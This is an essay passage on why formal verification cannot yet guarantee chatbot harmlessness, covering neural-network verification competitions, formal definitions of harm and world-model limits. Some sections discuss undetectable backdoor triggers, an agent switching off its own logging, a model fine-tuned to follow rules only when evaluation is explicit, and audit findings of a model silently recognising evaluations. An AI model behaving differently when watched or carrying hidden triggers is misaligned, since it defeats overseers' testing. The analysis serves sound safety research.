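| CIFAR-100 | Classifying images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
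| VGG-16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Verification tools have improved greatly. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, some properties took days and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Three tools also solved all 100 problems in a benchmark of networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, the construction used to prove that network verification is NP-complete. Those formulas had at most 100 variables, so the result doesn't contradict the proof.

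Parameter counts alone don't predict difficulty. VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, but some of the properties to be proved about it allowed only one pixel to change. α,β-CROWN failed on a third of the problems for the CIFAR-100 networks, which are about 40 times smaller, partly because that benchmark excluded the problems that a simple bounding method could solve.

Verifiers also make mistakes. One benchmark consisted of 50 false properties with well-hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, the runner-up, reported 12 as proved, and another tool, CORA, reported 18. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported that 190 of the 200 properties held, but α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of NNV's answers conflicted with a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues counted those 19 as errors when they allowed for small rounding differences between machines.

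One remedy is for the verifier to output a certificate that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes such a mechanism for the verifier Marabou. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates, but its organisers have made them a long-term goal.

### The distance to a frontier model

The ViT benchmark is the closest of these to the architecture of a language model. Its networks have only two or three layers and a reduced number of attention heads because transformers are so difficult to verify, and they use a simpler component in place of the standard layer normalisation. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The property to prove was that changing pixel values by up to 1/255 of their range could not change the answer. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 75 of the 200 problems unsolved.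 Another benchmark, whose networks have 500,000 to 68 million parameters, includes larger transformers, but only five numbers in its inputs vary.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark says a large language model has "a trillion parameters or so". That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger ViT network.

The competition's image classifiers are smaller than a chatbot, and they run only once per image. A chatbot runs its whole network once per token and feeds each token back in. A proof about a 500-token reply therefore has to cover 500 successive runs, and loose bounds on one run carry over to the next.

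A developer could use far more computation than 100 seconds on one graphics processor. But if every split doubles the number of open cases, a million times more computation allows only about 20 more rounds of splitting. Closing the gap would take better bounds or networks trained to be easy to verify, as well as more hardware.

### Why so many proofs are about robustness

About two thirds of the problems in the regular track concern local robustness, meaning whether a classifier's answer stays the same after small changes to one input. Most of the others concern whether the output stays within given bounds when the input stays within its own.

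Robustness is easy to state because it compares the network's outputs only with each other. A specification can require that two nearly identical pictures get the same label without defining what a cat is. But a network that labels every picture a cat is perfectly robust, so proving robustness does not prove that the labels are correct.

Requiring local robustness at every input is too strong. A series of tiny pixel changes can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so if no tiny change may ever alter the label, both pictures must get the same one. A sensible requirement would cover only the inputs that the network will receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set, so people usually settle for small regions around known examples. Local robustness is therefore partly a substitute for a property that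 nobody knows how to specify.

Seshia and colleagues argue that such notions of robustness have been useful for exposing weaknesses but "are not enough by themselves". Some misclassifications hardly matter to the system around the network, while others could be fatal. They propose to compare scenes instead of pixels:

s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

Here s and s′ describe similar scenes, such as the same pedestrian in a red coat and in a blue one, and R turns a description into an image. This is closer to what a car manufacturer cares about, but the proof applies to real scenes only as far as R depicts them accurately. The competition has a few benchmarks of this kind, including MetaRoom, which uses a detailed 3D scan of a room to work out how the image changes when a robot's camera moves. The properties to be proved cover movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

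With text, even small changes are hard to define. One of the two networks in the safeNLP benchmark detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. For each such question, the benchmark's designers generated variants with changed letters, words or phrasing. They used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers, then took the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The verifier must prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in that box.

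A rephrasing that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. Most points in the box may also correspond to no sentence, so the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found in 647 of the 1,080 boxes may not correspond to sentences that fool the classifiers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between meaningful inputs and the numbers that represent them the embedding gap.

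The standard file format for properties, VNN-LIB, has also limited what people verify. In the version that Cordeiro and colleagues examined, a property could refer to only one network and couldn't refer to its hidden units. Stating local robustness for one small image took a couple of thousand lines. For a power-grid benchmark, researchers moved the trigonometric functions in the safety constraints into the network because VNN-LIB couldn't express them. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the format on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025.

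People chose many of these properties because they could state them, but they also chose problems that the tools had some chance of solving. The ViT benchmark uses scaled-down transformers for that reason, and a benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half the tool teams vote for it. We therefore can't tell from the competition's success rate which obstacle comes first for the properties people left out.

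Engineers chose some other properties because they matter. The designers of the ACAS Xu software wrote the first nine of its properties. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Even this property concerns only the advice, not whether the aircraft collide. Sasaki et al. note in the 2026 report of ARCH-COMP, a sister competition, that VNN-COMP focuses on networks in isolation, while ARCH-COMP deals with networks that control a physical system over time.

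### Easy to state and still unproved

Some properties of a frontier model can be stated without defining harm. For example, a developer might want to prove that no prompt of up to 100 tokens makes the model print a secret key of 2,000 random digits that appeared in its training data.

The statement needs two conditions. The first is the assumption that the model always picks the most likely token. A chatbot usually picks each token at random, and softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any string could otherwise appear. The second is a limit on prompt length, because a user who already had the key could otherwise paste it in and ask the model to repeat it. A limit of a hundred tokens prevents this because that is too few to encode 2,000 random digits.

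These conditions make the property exact, and a counting argument proves it for almost every key. There are about 10^470 prompts and 10^2000 possible keys. If every reply were a million digits long, the replies would together contain at most about 10^476 different keys. The probability that any reply contains a key drawn at random after training is therefore below 10^−1500. The argument doesn't work for the key in the training data, because the model may have memorised it. A proof about that key has to analyse the model's weights, and nobody has produced one for a frontier model.

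A hidden trigger is a phrase that makes a model behave in a way it otherwise doesn't. Suppose an AI agent must never issue the command that turns off its own logging, whatever anyone asks. The developer could take 1,000 ordinary tasks and try to prove that no ten-token phrase added to any of them makes the agent issue the command. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each task has about 10^47 such phrases. Dalrymple and colleagues note that someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

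The general claim that a model has no hidden triggers is harder to state than a claim about one specific forbidden command. Ordinary instructions also change what a model does, so for the general claim someone has to decide which changes are legitimate.

Both statements are already well defined, yet nobody has proved either. For properties of a frontier model's weights, the difficulty of checking prevents a proof even when the specification takes one sentence. This rules out one of the two routes in premise 4 of the thesis, that current verifiers could handle a frontier model once they had a correct definition. The premise now depends on the other route, in which engineers design the system so that a check that needs less computation is enough. This is easy for the secret key, because a gatekeeper can search each reply for the digits.

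### Weaker guarantees than a proof

A proof is not the only kind of evidence a verifier can give. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Tests generated at random from templates |
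| 4 | An automated search that uses the system's responses to choose new inputs |
| 5 | The same kind of search, guided by the system's internal states as well |
| 6 | A probabilistic method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Level 6 combined with a guided search that tries the most suspicious inputs first |
| 8 | Level 7 with a known limit on how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
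| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. Red-teaming and automated testing of frontier models fall between levels 1 and 5. A correct proof from α,β-CROWN is at level 9, but only for the small network and stated property it covers. Level 10 matters less for formal proofs because a small program can check them. Tegmark mentions one that is 350 lines of Python.

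Level 8 helps little with the secret key, though it sounds like a compromise between testing and proof. After a trillion prompts, about 10^470 would remain untested. Random tests can usefully bound how often a model fails on typical inputs, provided that the inputs in use resemble those in the tests. But someone who plants a trigger will choose a phrase that such tests are very unlikely to contain.

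### Extracting the algorithm

Some leading advocates of formal proof don't expect anyone to verify the weights of a frontier model. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has conceded that bounding methods are unlikely to be practical for transformers. He gives this as the reason his own proposals check a model's outputs rather than its weights.

Tegmark, who has worked with Omohundro on these proposals, suggests another way to avoid having to prove anything about a network's weights. Developers would train a network to do a task, then use an automated tool to extract the algorithm it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is much easier to verify. The code would then replace the network.

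Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time, until it added binary numbers perfectly. Their tool turned the network into a Python program that goes through the digits and carries when necessary. They then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those that never appeared in training.

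Tegmark calls this a toy example, and planned to follow it with a benchmark of more varied algorithmic tasks. People already knew a short algorithm for addition, but there may be no comparably short program behind most of what a language model does. Tegmark responds that the vast majority of a large model's parameters store facts, so developers could move the facts into a database and verify the much smaller part that contains algorithms. That would make verification easier if the two can be separated. But a model's facts also affect whether its advice is safe, because a correct algorithm that looks up the wrong drug dose still gives dangerous advice.

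Addition also has a specification that everyone accepts, namely that the output must equal the sum of the inputs. Someone who extracted the part of a chatbot that decides when to refuse a request would still need to specify which requests it should refuse.

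## Why harmlessness is hard to state formally

Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally define when a picture shows a pedestrian, though that is a simpler question than whether a reply is harmful. A specification for a pedestrian detector would have to define which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian, and the only known standard is human judgment. A formula that got every picture right would itself be a pedestrian detector, so writing it would mean building by hand what the network has to learn.

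Some useful properties can be stated without the missing definition, including monotonicity, which is on Seshia and colleagues' list. If two loan applicants differ only in income, a network that approves the one who earns less should also approve the one who earns more. A bank can require this without defining "creditworthy". The developer of a medical chatbot could similarly require that a larger dose never get a weaker warning, but a chatbot that never warns anyone would satisfy that rule.

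Specifying the whole car instead of the network worked for automatic brakes because the car's requirement concerns positions and distances, which are easy to define. Specifying the consequences of a chatbot's reply instead of the reply itself doesn't simplify the requirement in the same way. The consequences may include illness, debt or humiliation, and someone still has to decide which count as harm and whether the reply caused them.

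### The chatbot that never gives harmful advice

Dalrymple and colleagues give three reasons why it is difficult to formalise the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice:

1. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend in complicated ways on many facts about the world.
2. "Harm" is vague and has borderline cases.
3. One could instead forbid advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network.

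They conclude that a robust definition of harmlessness would need a very detailed world model, but they don't call the task impossible. They expect similar trouble with requirements that an AI never lie or always follow instructions.

A developer could settle for a proxy, meaning a property that is easier to measure and usually accompanies harm. For advice about medicines, the proxy might be whether a reply states a number of milligrams above the licensed maximum. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can stop tracking harm once a system optimises against it, an effect economists call Goodhart's law. A chatbot trained to avoid stating such numbers might give the same doses in spoonfuls.

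### One answer, three readers

Suppose three people ask a chatbot, in the same words, for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. One is a nurse checking a chart, one is a parent whose small child has a fever, and one is thinking about an overdose. The chatbot sends all three the same correct reply, which gives the adult limit and warns that exceeding it can damage the liver. The nurse avoids a mistake, but the parent may give the child an adult dose, and the person considering an overdose may use the warning to plan one.

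A rule over the text alone is a function g(m, r) that takes the message m and the reply r and returns "allow" or "forbid". Whether the reply does harm is a function h(m, r, c), which also depends on the reader's circumstances c. Since m and r are the same for all three readers, g must return the same verdict for all of them, but h varies with their circumstances. So no g can match h, even if g is a long, sophisticated rule or a trained classifier.

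This proves impossibility only for definitions of harm that omit something harm depends on. A definition that takes c as an input is unaffected. The chatbot could ask users who they are, which would bring part of c into the text, but the person in crisis could falsely claim to be a nurse.

A cautious developer might forbid every reply that would harm anyone who could plausibly have sent the message. This is a sound overapproximation of harm. If the message asks about a child's dose of a medicine, a nurse who gets no answer would have to look it up elsewhere, which is a small loss. However, a parent who gets no answer may guess and make the child ill. If that counts as harm done by the chatbot, even a refusal harms one of the possible senders, and there may be no reply that satisfies the rule.

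A better reply would add that children's doses depend on weight and give the number of a crisis line. It would probably help both the parent and the person in crisis, but no wording can guarantee that nobody comes to harm. A realistic requirement would instead limit the probability of harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that of a million people who send the message, 20 would use the answer to hurt themselves and 300 would make a dangerous mistake without it. A rule that permits at most 50 such cases per million would allow the answer and forbid the refusal. That rule is precise, but someone has to estimate who sends the message and what they do next, and decide that 50 cases are acceptable.

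### Two mathematical definitions of harm

Philosophers have found harm hard to define even in words. Ben Bradley concluded in 2012 that the notion is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that people should replace it with better-behaved ones. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote this verdict and then offer a formal definition, which Dalrymple and colleagues cite as a possible basis for safety specifications. (Halpern is an author of both papers.)

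The definition uses a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations that determine each variable from its causes. One variable, O, is the outcome for the person concerned. A utility function u scores outcomes from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a default utility d serves as the standard of comparison. An event X = x that leads to outcome o harms the person if there are an alternative x′ and an outcome o′ that meet two conditions:

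H1: u(o) < d

H2: X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′, and u(o) < u(o′)

So the outcome must be worse than the default, and the event must have caused it in place of something better. "Causes" has a technical meaning here. Both x and o must actually have occurred, and changing x to x′ must produce o′. While making that change, one may hold any other variables at the values they actually had. (A further condition excludes causes with irrelevant parts.)

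Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the amount of harm as well. They compare an action a with a default action ā. If a led to outcome y in context x, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have had. P is the probability of y* under the default action, given what actually happened, and U is the person's utility. The max keeps cases where the default would have been worse from cancelling cases where it would have been better.

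#### A preemption case

In preemption, one cause prevents another that would have had the same effect. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Let A = 1 if Alice steals them and E = 1 if Eve does, so E = 1 − A. Bob's utility is 1 if he keeps the clubs and 0 if he loses them.

If the default is that Alice doesn't steal, the formula gives max{0, 0 − 0} = 0, because Eve would have taken the clubs anyway. Yet Alice seems to have harmed Bob. Richens and colleagues handle this with a path-specific version of the formula, which ignores the effect of Alice's action on Eve. It changes A to 0 but keeps E at its actual value of 0, so Bob keeps his clubs and the harm is 1.

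Beckers and colleagues' definition yields the same result without a special version, because its notion of cause already allows us to hold E fixed. With d = 1, both H1 and H2 are satisfied. Their own example is a heart attack that kills Batman a millisecond before a flaming cannonball would have.

Preemption arises for chatbots whenever a bad answer is also available elsewhere. Suppose a chatbot recommends a fraudulent investment that the reader would otherwise have found on a website a minute later. The chatbot did no harm under the basic formula but is responsible for the whole loss under the path-specific one. Anyone writing a safety specification would have to choose which formula applies.

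#### A risky treatment

Richens and colleagues also consider a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are the same, but doctors would favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone.

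The formula captures this preference. Let utility be 1 for survival and 0 for death, and let the default be no treatment. Nobody who dies after treatment 1 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills the 20% who are allergic, and half of them would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, applied to one patient at a time, the answer depends on which alternatives the model contains. If the only alternative is no treatment, the two definitions agree. If every patient could also have had the other treatment, then treatment 1 harms anyone who dies after it but would have survived treatment 2. That is 80% of the 20% who die, or 16% of all patients. Treatment 2 also comes out at 16%, so the difference between the treatments disappears:

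| Treatment | Patients who survive | Expected harm compared with no treatment | Patients harmed if the only alternative is no treatment | Patients harmed if the other treatment is also an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0 | 0% | 16% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.1 | 10% | 16% |

(The middle column uses Richens and colleagues' formula and the last two use Beckers and colleagues' definition. The figures assume that a patient's allergy, response to treatment 1 and chance of recovering untreated are independent.)

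Richens and colleagues object that people normally call a drug less effective, not harmful, if another drug would have worked better for a particular patient. Beckers and colleagues object to default actions. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the formula compares the treatment with itself and finds no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline and needn't be the proper thing to do, so here the treatment should be compared with no treatment. This gives the right answer, but only because the user knew which baseline would give it.

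### What the definitions leave to the user

Both definitions turn "harm" into mathematics, but only after someone has made several choices:

| Input | Beckers and colleagues | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Variables, their possible values and equations | The same, with probabilities for unobserved factors |
| Utilities | A score for each outcome | The affected person's utility function |
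| Baseline | A default utility | A default action or policy |
| Other choices | Which alternative actions to include | Which causal paths to count |

The choice of baseline alone can determine whether an act counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a diner who doesn't tip a waiter. They would set the default utility at the waiter's income with the tip in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, and at the income without one in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The diner therefore harms the waiter in the United States but not in those European countries, even though the equations and utilities are the same in both places.

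The list of alternatives can matter just as much. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, an autonomous car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash and injures Bob, who is in the driver's seat. In the manufacturer's model, the car's only alternative is to do nothing. Bob's model includes a third option, in which the car alerts him and he steers clear. Beckers and colleagues say that an action strictly harms someone if it meets H1 and H2 and the alternative would not have led to an even worse outcome. By that standard, the car strictly harmed Bob in his model but not in the manufacturer's. They say their analysis makes the dispute precise but doesn't settle it.

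Richens and colleagues describe two cases with the same equations and the same utilities. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. Intuitively, Alice harmed Bob in the first case but not in the second. A formula that takes only the equations and utilities, and uses the same baseline for both cases, must give them the same verdict. Richens and colleagues get the intuitive verdicts by counting only the direct causal path in the theft and all causal paths in the shooting.

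Even when someone has made all these choices, outcome data may not determine the amount of harm. A perfect trial of treatment 2 would show that 20% of patients die with it and 50% die without it. The harm is the share of patients who die with it and would have lived without it, which the trial can't measure because no patient can be both treated and untreated. The harm is 0 if everyone with the allergy would have died of the disease anyway, and 0.2 if they would all have recovered. The earlier figure of 0.1 came from assuming that having the allergy is independent of whether a patient would recover without treatment. In the painkiller example, a developer would have to know what the person in crisis would have done without the reply.

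In narrow settings, people can supply these inputs. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) covers software that helps human experts make predictions. It defines harm by comparing an expert's prediction with the software to the same expert's prediction without it. The user picks a limit α, and the method looks for settings that keep expected harm below that limit. The definition works well because "harm" in this setting means little more than a mistake.

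Applying the definitions can also take a lot of computation. Beckers and colleagues note that deciding whether harm occurred is at least DP-hard, where DP is a complexity class that contains both NP and coNP. They don't expect this to matter in practice, because they think causal models of harm will have few enough variables for a computer to try every possibility. Richens and colleagues doubt this, since most machine-learning problems have far too many actions and outcomes to enumerate. A model of how a chatbot's replies affect its readers would probably need many variables.

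### Advice that the AI believes to be harmful

A rule about the AI's beliefs would avoid much of this work, because it concerns how the AI represents the world rather than the world itself. But someone would have to find out what the AI believes.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define an AI's belief as a probability statement that follows from its internal causal model. They prove that observers can't, in general, infer from behaviour alone how harmful an AI believes its decisions to be. This holds even for an AI that maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where people observe it.

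Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The observers know exactly how often each treatment succeeds and how success correlates with blood pressure. Two causal models fit all these observations. Suppose the AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. In one model, A would succeed in 20% of these patients and B in 80%. In the other, A would succeed in 80% and B in 40%. So the observers can't tell which treatment the AI believes is better for these patients. Bellot and colleagues also derive bounds on what the AI might prefer, and in some settings the bounds are tight enough to rule out a dangerous decision.

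Developers can examine a network's internal computations as well as its behaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) in words, and a third to reconstruct the activations from the description. In a pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented its situation as an evaluation but its output didn't mention this.

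This is real progress, but it is not yet a basis for a proof. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, but it doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. A specification that relied on such descriptions would in effect define "believes" as the output of another trained network.

A formal treatment of beliefs would probably need a much fuller account of how neural networks work, which at least one leading team has made less of a priority. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the networks' mechanisms, but now concentrates more on research that could help safety work within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, so people learn less from reading what they write. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos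 5.2, which is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models.

A rule that forbids a chatbot from doing what it believes is harmful would still allow some harm, even if we could read its beliefs perfectly, because those beliefs can be wrong. A chatbot that mistakenly believes an adult dose is safe for a small child could recommend it without breaking the rule, and a chatbot with no beliefs about harm would never break it.

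### Passing tests as a definition

Developers might give up on a definition and treat a model as harmless if it behaves well in a large enough set of tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, explains why passing tests doesn't pin down what a model will do elsewhere. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about a model's values or rules, and let E be an evaluation. The hypotheses are normatively indistinguishable under E if they predict the same distribution of results:

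P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every set of results D that E can produce

For instance, θ could be "always gives appropriate warnings about medicines" and θ′ could be "gives them whenever the conversation looks like a test". Santos-Grueiro proves that good behaviour in tests is not enough to tell such hypotheses apart if the evaluation is finite, the model can react to some signal that correlates with being evaluated, and the possible policies include ones like θ′.

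To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to follow its rules when the prompt made clear that it was being evaluated. Its behaviour diverged when the context only implied this. The training was ordinary supervised learning and needed no harmful content.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns finite tests, not proofs. It isn't evidence that harmlessness has no definition, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that tests are useless or that the fine-tuned model has deceptive intentions. If someone could state which replies are acceptable in every conversation, a proof could separate θ from θ′, because they lead to different replies somewhere. Defining "harmless" as "passes this set of tests" doesn't remove the need for that statement.

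### Who chooses the definition

Großmann argues that "human values" don't supply a single, fixed target for AI systems, and distinguishes three problems in specifying one.

The normative problem is deciding what the target should be. People's values conflict. Großmann cites Peter Eckersley (2018), who used impossibility theorems about collective choice to argue that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement.

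The epistemic problem is finding out what people actually want and what an action will lead to. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. This help seems harmless, but it could be dangerous if a pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction emerges later or already exists unnoticed, as either might.

The standard for harmlessness changes over time, and AI systems may themselves change it. People who talk to AI systems every day may gradually accept more independent behaviour from them. A system could then meet a later standard partly because it had changed that standard.

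The epistemic problem becomes easier if a specification judges actions by what was knowable at the time, as negligence law does. Großmann favours this approach. Under it, an AI that invented the transformer in 2000 would not become misaligned in retrospect if transformers later caused severe harm. For the painkiller question, the standard would be whether the reply was reasonable given the conversation. The rule would then be a function of the text after all, since the chatbot has no other information. The readers' circumstances would still enter the rule as probabilities, such as how likely it is that someone who writes this message is in crisis.

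To address the normative problem, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) propose choosing the principles through a fair process, so that nobody has to find the one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that such a set exists, but replies that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process.

That may understate how much the move achieves. People who disagree deeply about values often accept the result of a vote or a court case, and a specification needs a definition that people accept more than it needs one that everybody thinks is correct. The larger gap is that a fair process would most likely produce principles in ordinary language, such as "do not help people to injure themselves", and someone would still have to supply the causal model, the utilities and the baseline. Because of the dynamic problem, a proof would also hold only for the principles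 in force when they were formalised.

### Impossible, expensive or disputed

The three reasons that Dalrymple and colleagues give involve different kinds of difficulty. The fact that harmlessness depends on the world makes a definition impossible only if the rule must use the text alone and still match what actually happens to each reader. A definition may also refer to the readers' circumstances, and the difficulty is then building a world model that describes them well enough.

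People disagree about borderline cases, so no single definition will satisfy everyone. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once. A developer could require every reply to be acceptable under all of them, but if one specification forbids answering the painkiller question and another forbids refusing, no reply is allowed.

Bellot and colleagues proved that an AI's beliefs cannot be read reliably from its behaviour alone, and reading them from its activations is still an open research problem.

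Nora Ammann, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, has conceded that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because formally specifying safety seems intractable in a domain as open as natural language. Her concession carries some weight because she made it while defending the approach against its critics. It is still a judgement about feasibility rather than a proof of impossibility, and she is more hopeful about well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains.

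So the first premise of the thesis, that nobody has a formal statement of harmlessness that a machine could apply to a chatbot's replies and that matches what people mean by the word, looks sound. The second, that more effort with known methods won't soon produce one, is less certain. Short formulas for harm already exist, but applying them would require a model of the people who read the replies, which AI systems might help to build, and an agreed baseline, which people would have to choose.

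## Effects in the world and the models they require

To apply a formula for harm, a verifier needs a world model that describes the effects of each reply. The proof is about that model, so it holds for the world only if the model is right.

The world model in Jackson's formula E, S ⊢ R is E, the assertions about the environment. For the zoo turnstile, E consisted of two facts that an engineer could confirm in an afternoon, but for a chatbot it has to describe how people respond to advice.

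### The gap between model and world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up the rising moon. Officials doubted the report because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) sees no reason to think that proving the warning software correct would have prevented the false alarm. A proof would have shown only that the program met its specification, and both were based on a model of the world that left out the moon.

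Smith pictures a program, a model and the world in a row. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but nobody has a theory of how a model relates to the world. Program verification covers only the first relation, so Smith wants computer scientists to call what it proves "relative consistency" rather than "correctness". Simulations have the same limit because they run inside the model.

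James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that algorithms can be verified deductively because they are logical structures, but that programs are causal models of those structures, so a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform is impossible even in theory. Lawrence Paulson replies in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that theoretical physics also consists of theorems about models, and those theorems predict eclipses. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against the claim that verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, how fast the kernel runs, and whether its interface is the one they intended.

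Paulson's reply is convincing for kernels, partly because engineers build chips to behave like the digital model that programmers use. Chips can still depart from that model, as in an attack called Rowhammer, where a program reads certain memory cells over and over until neighbouring bits flip. But a manufacturer can redesign a chip to fit the model better, while nobody can do that with the people who read a chatbot's output.

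Smith expected models to work best in what Terry Winograd called systematic domains, where people have already defined the relevant objects and relationships. Telephone companies can model their lines and connections, and even how much people will use them, but Smith thought it impossible to model what people say, which is all a chatbot deals with.

In a column that egdaylight quotes, the software engineer Nancy Leveson similarly attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. She adds that complex physical systems have no complete discrete mathematical models.

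### Dickson's argument

In 2024, Andrew Dickson used the gap between model and world to argue against guaranteed safe AI. The argument has four premises:

1. A proof derives its conclusions from a complete set of rules.
2. Biology has no such rules, and human society is further still from having them.
3. Even with the rules, a proof would need detailed data about the initial conditions, which nobody can collect.
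4. The most serious threats from AI involve people's bodies or minds.

Dickson concludes that strong guarantees against those threats are out of reach in the near term. At best, people will prove things about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

Much of the support for the second premise comes from the limits of current simulations. In 2022, researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell with two billion atoms, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. For the third premise, Dickson cites a team at Google that spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes. Misinformation looks even harder to model because the developer doesn't know whose mind to model. The person who receives a chatbot's reply might post it online or put it in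 a speech.

Dickson also describes the use of formal methods on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a tool called PropCheck to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail. By one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. The proof didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing itself.

Omohundro disputes the second premise. He says physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and engineers have derived reliable rules from it. People have built about five million bridges, very few of which collapse, and a proof assistant could check that a new design follows the rules. A commenter answered that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to fall could look for a design that satisfies every rule and collapses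 anyway. This seems a more serious problem than any gap in physics, because a model can be accurate for every bridge people would normally build and still be wrong about the one a hostile designer picks.

Martinez Suñe disputes the conclusion because Dickson describes the goal as a failure rate of 0%, whereas a safety specification can allow some probability of harm. The goal is then to prove an upper limit on that probability. Dickson replied that a limit of 1% would be of little use for a machine that might make a pathogen, and that a proof with 50% confidence would need a model almost as detailed as a proof with near certainty would. The first point is fair, but a specification could set a far lower limit. The second assumes that the limit has to come from a detailed simulation, an assumption Ammann rejects in defending guaranteed safe AI.

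### Moving the problem into the model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular testing library for Python, raised a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. There are gaps between the properties people care about and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. In Hatfield-Dodds's view, a framework with a world model, a specification and a verifier has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

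Moving a problem can be worthwhile if the new claims are easier to confirm, as they were for the turnstile. The objection therefore has force when the claims in the world model are about as hard to establish as the safety claim they support. "This reply will harm nobody" is an example, because modeling what readers will do requires answering most of the original question.

Ammann's reply is that a world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. It only has to be a sound overapproximation, which leaves out nothing that could really happen. Let W(a) be the set of outcomes that an action a could have in the world, and M(a) the set of outcomes that the model allows. Then a is safe if

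W(a) ⊆ M(a) ⊆ Safe

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The verifier proves the second inclusion. The first says that the model is sound, and people have to establish it by other means.

Ammann's example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. The prediction is accurate but not precise, and it is enough for a proof if the equipment can tolerate 60.

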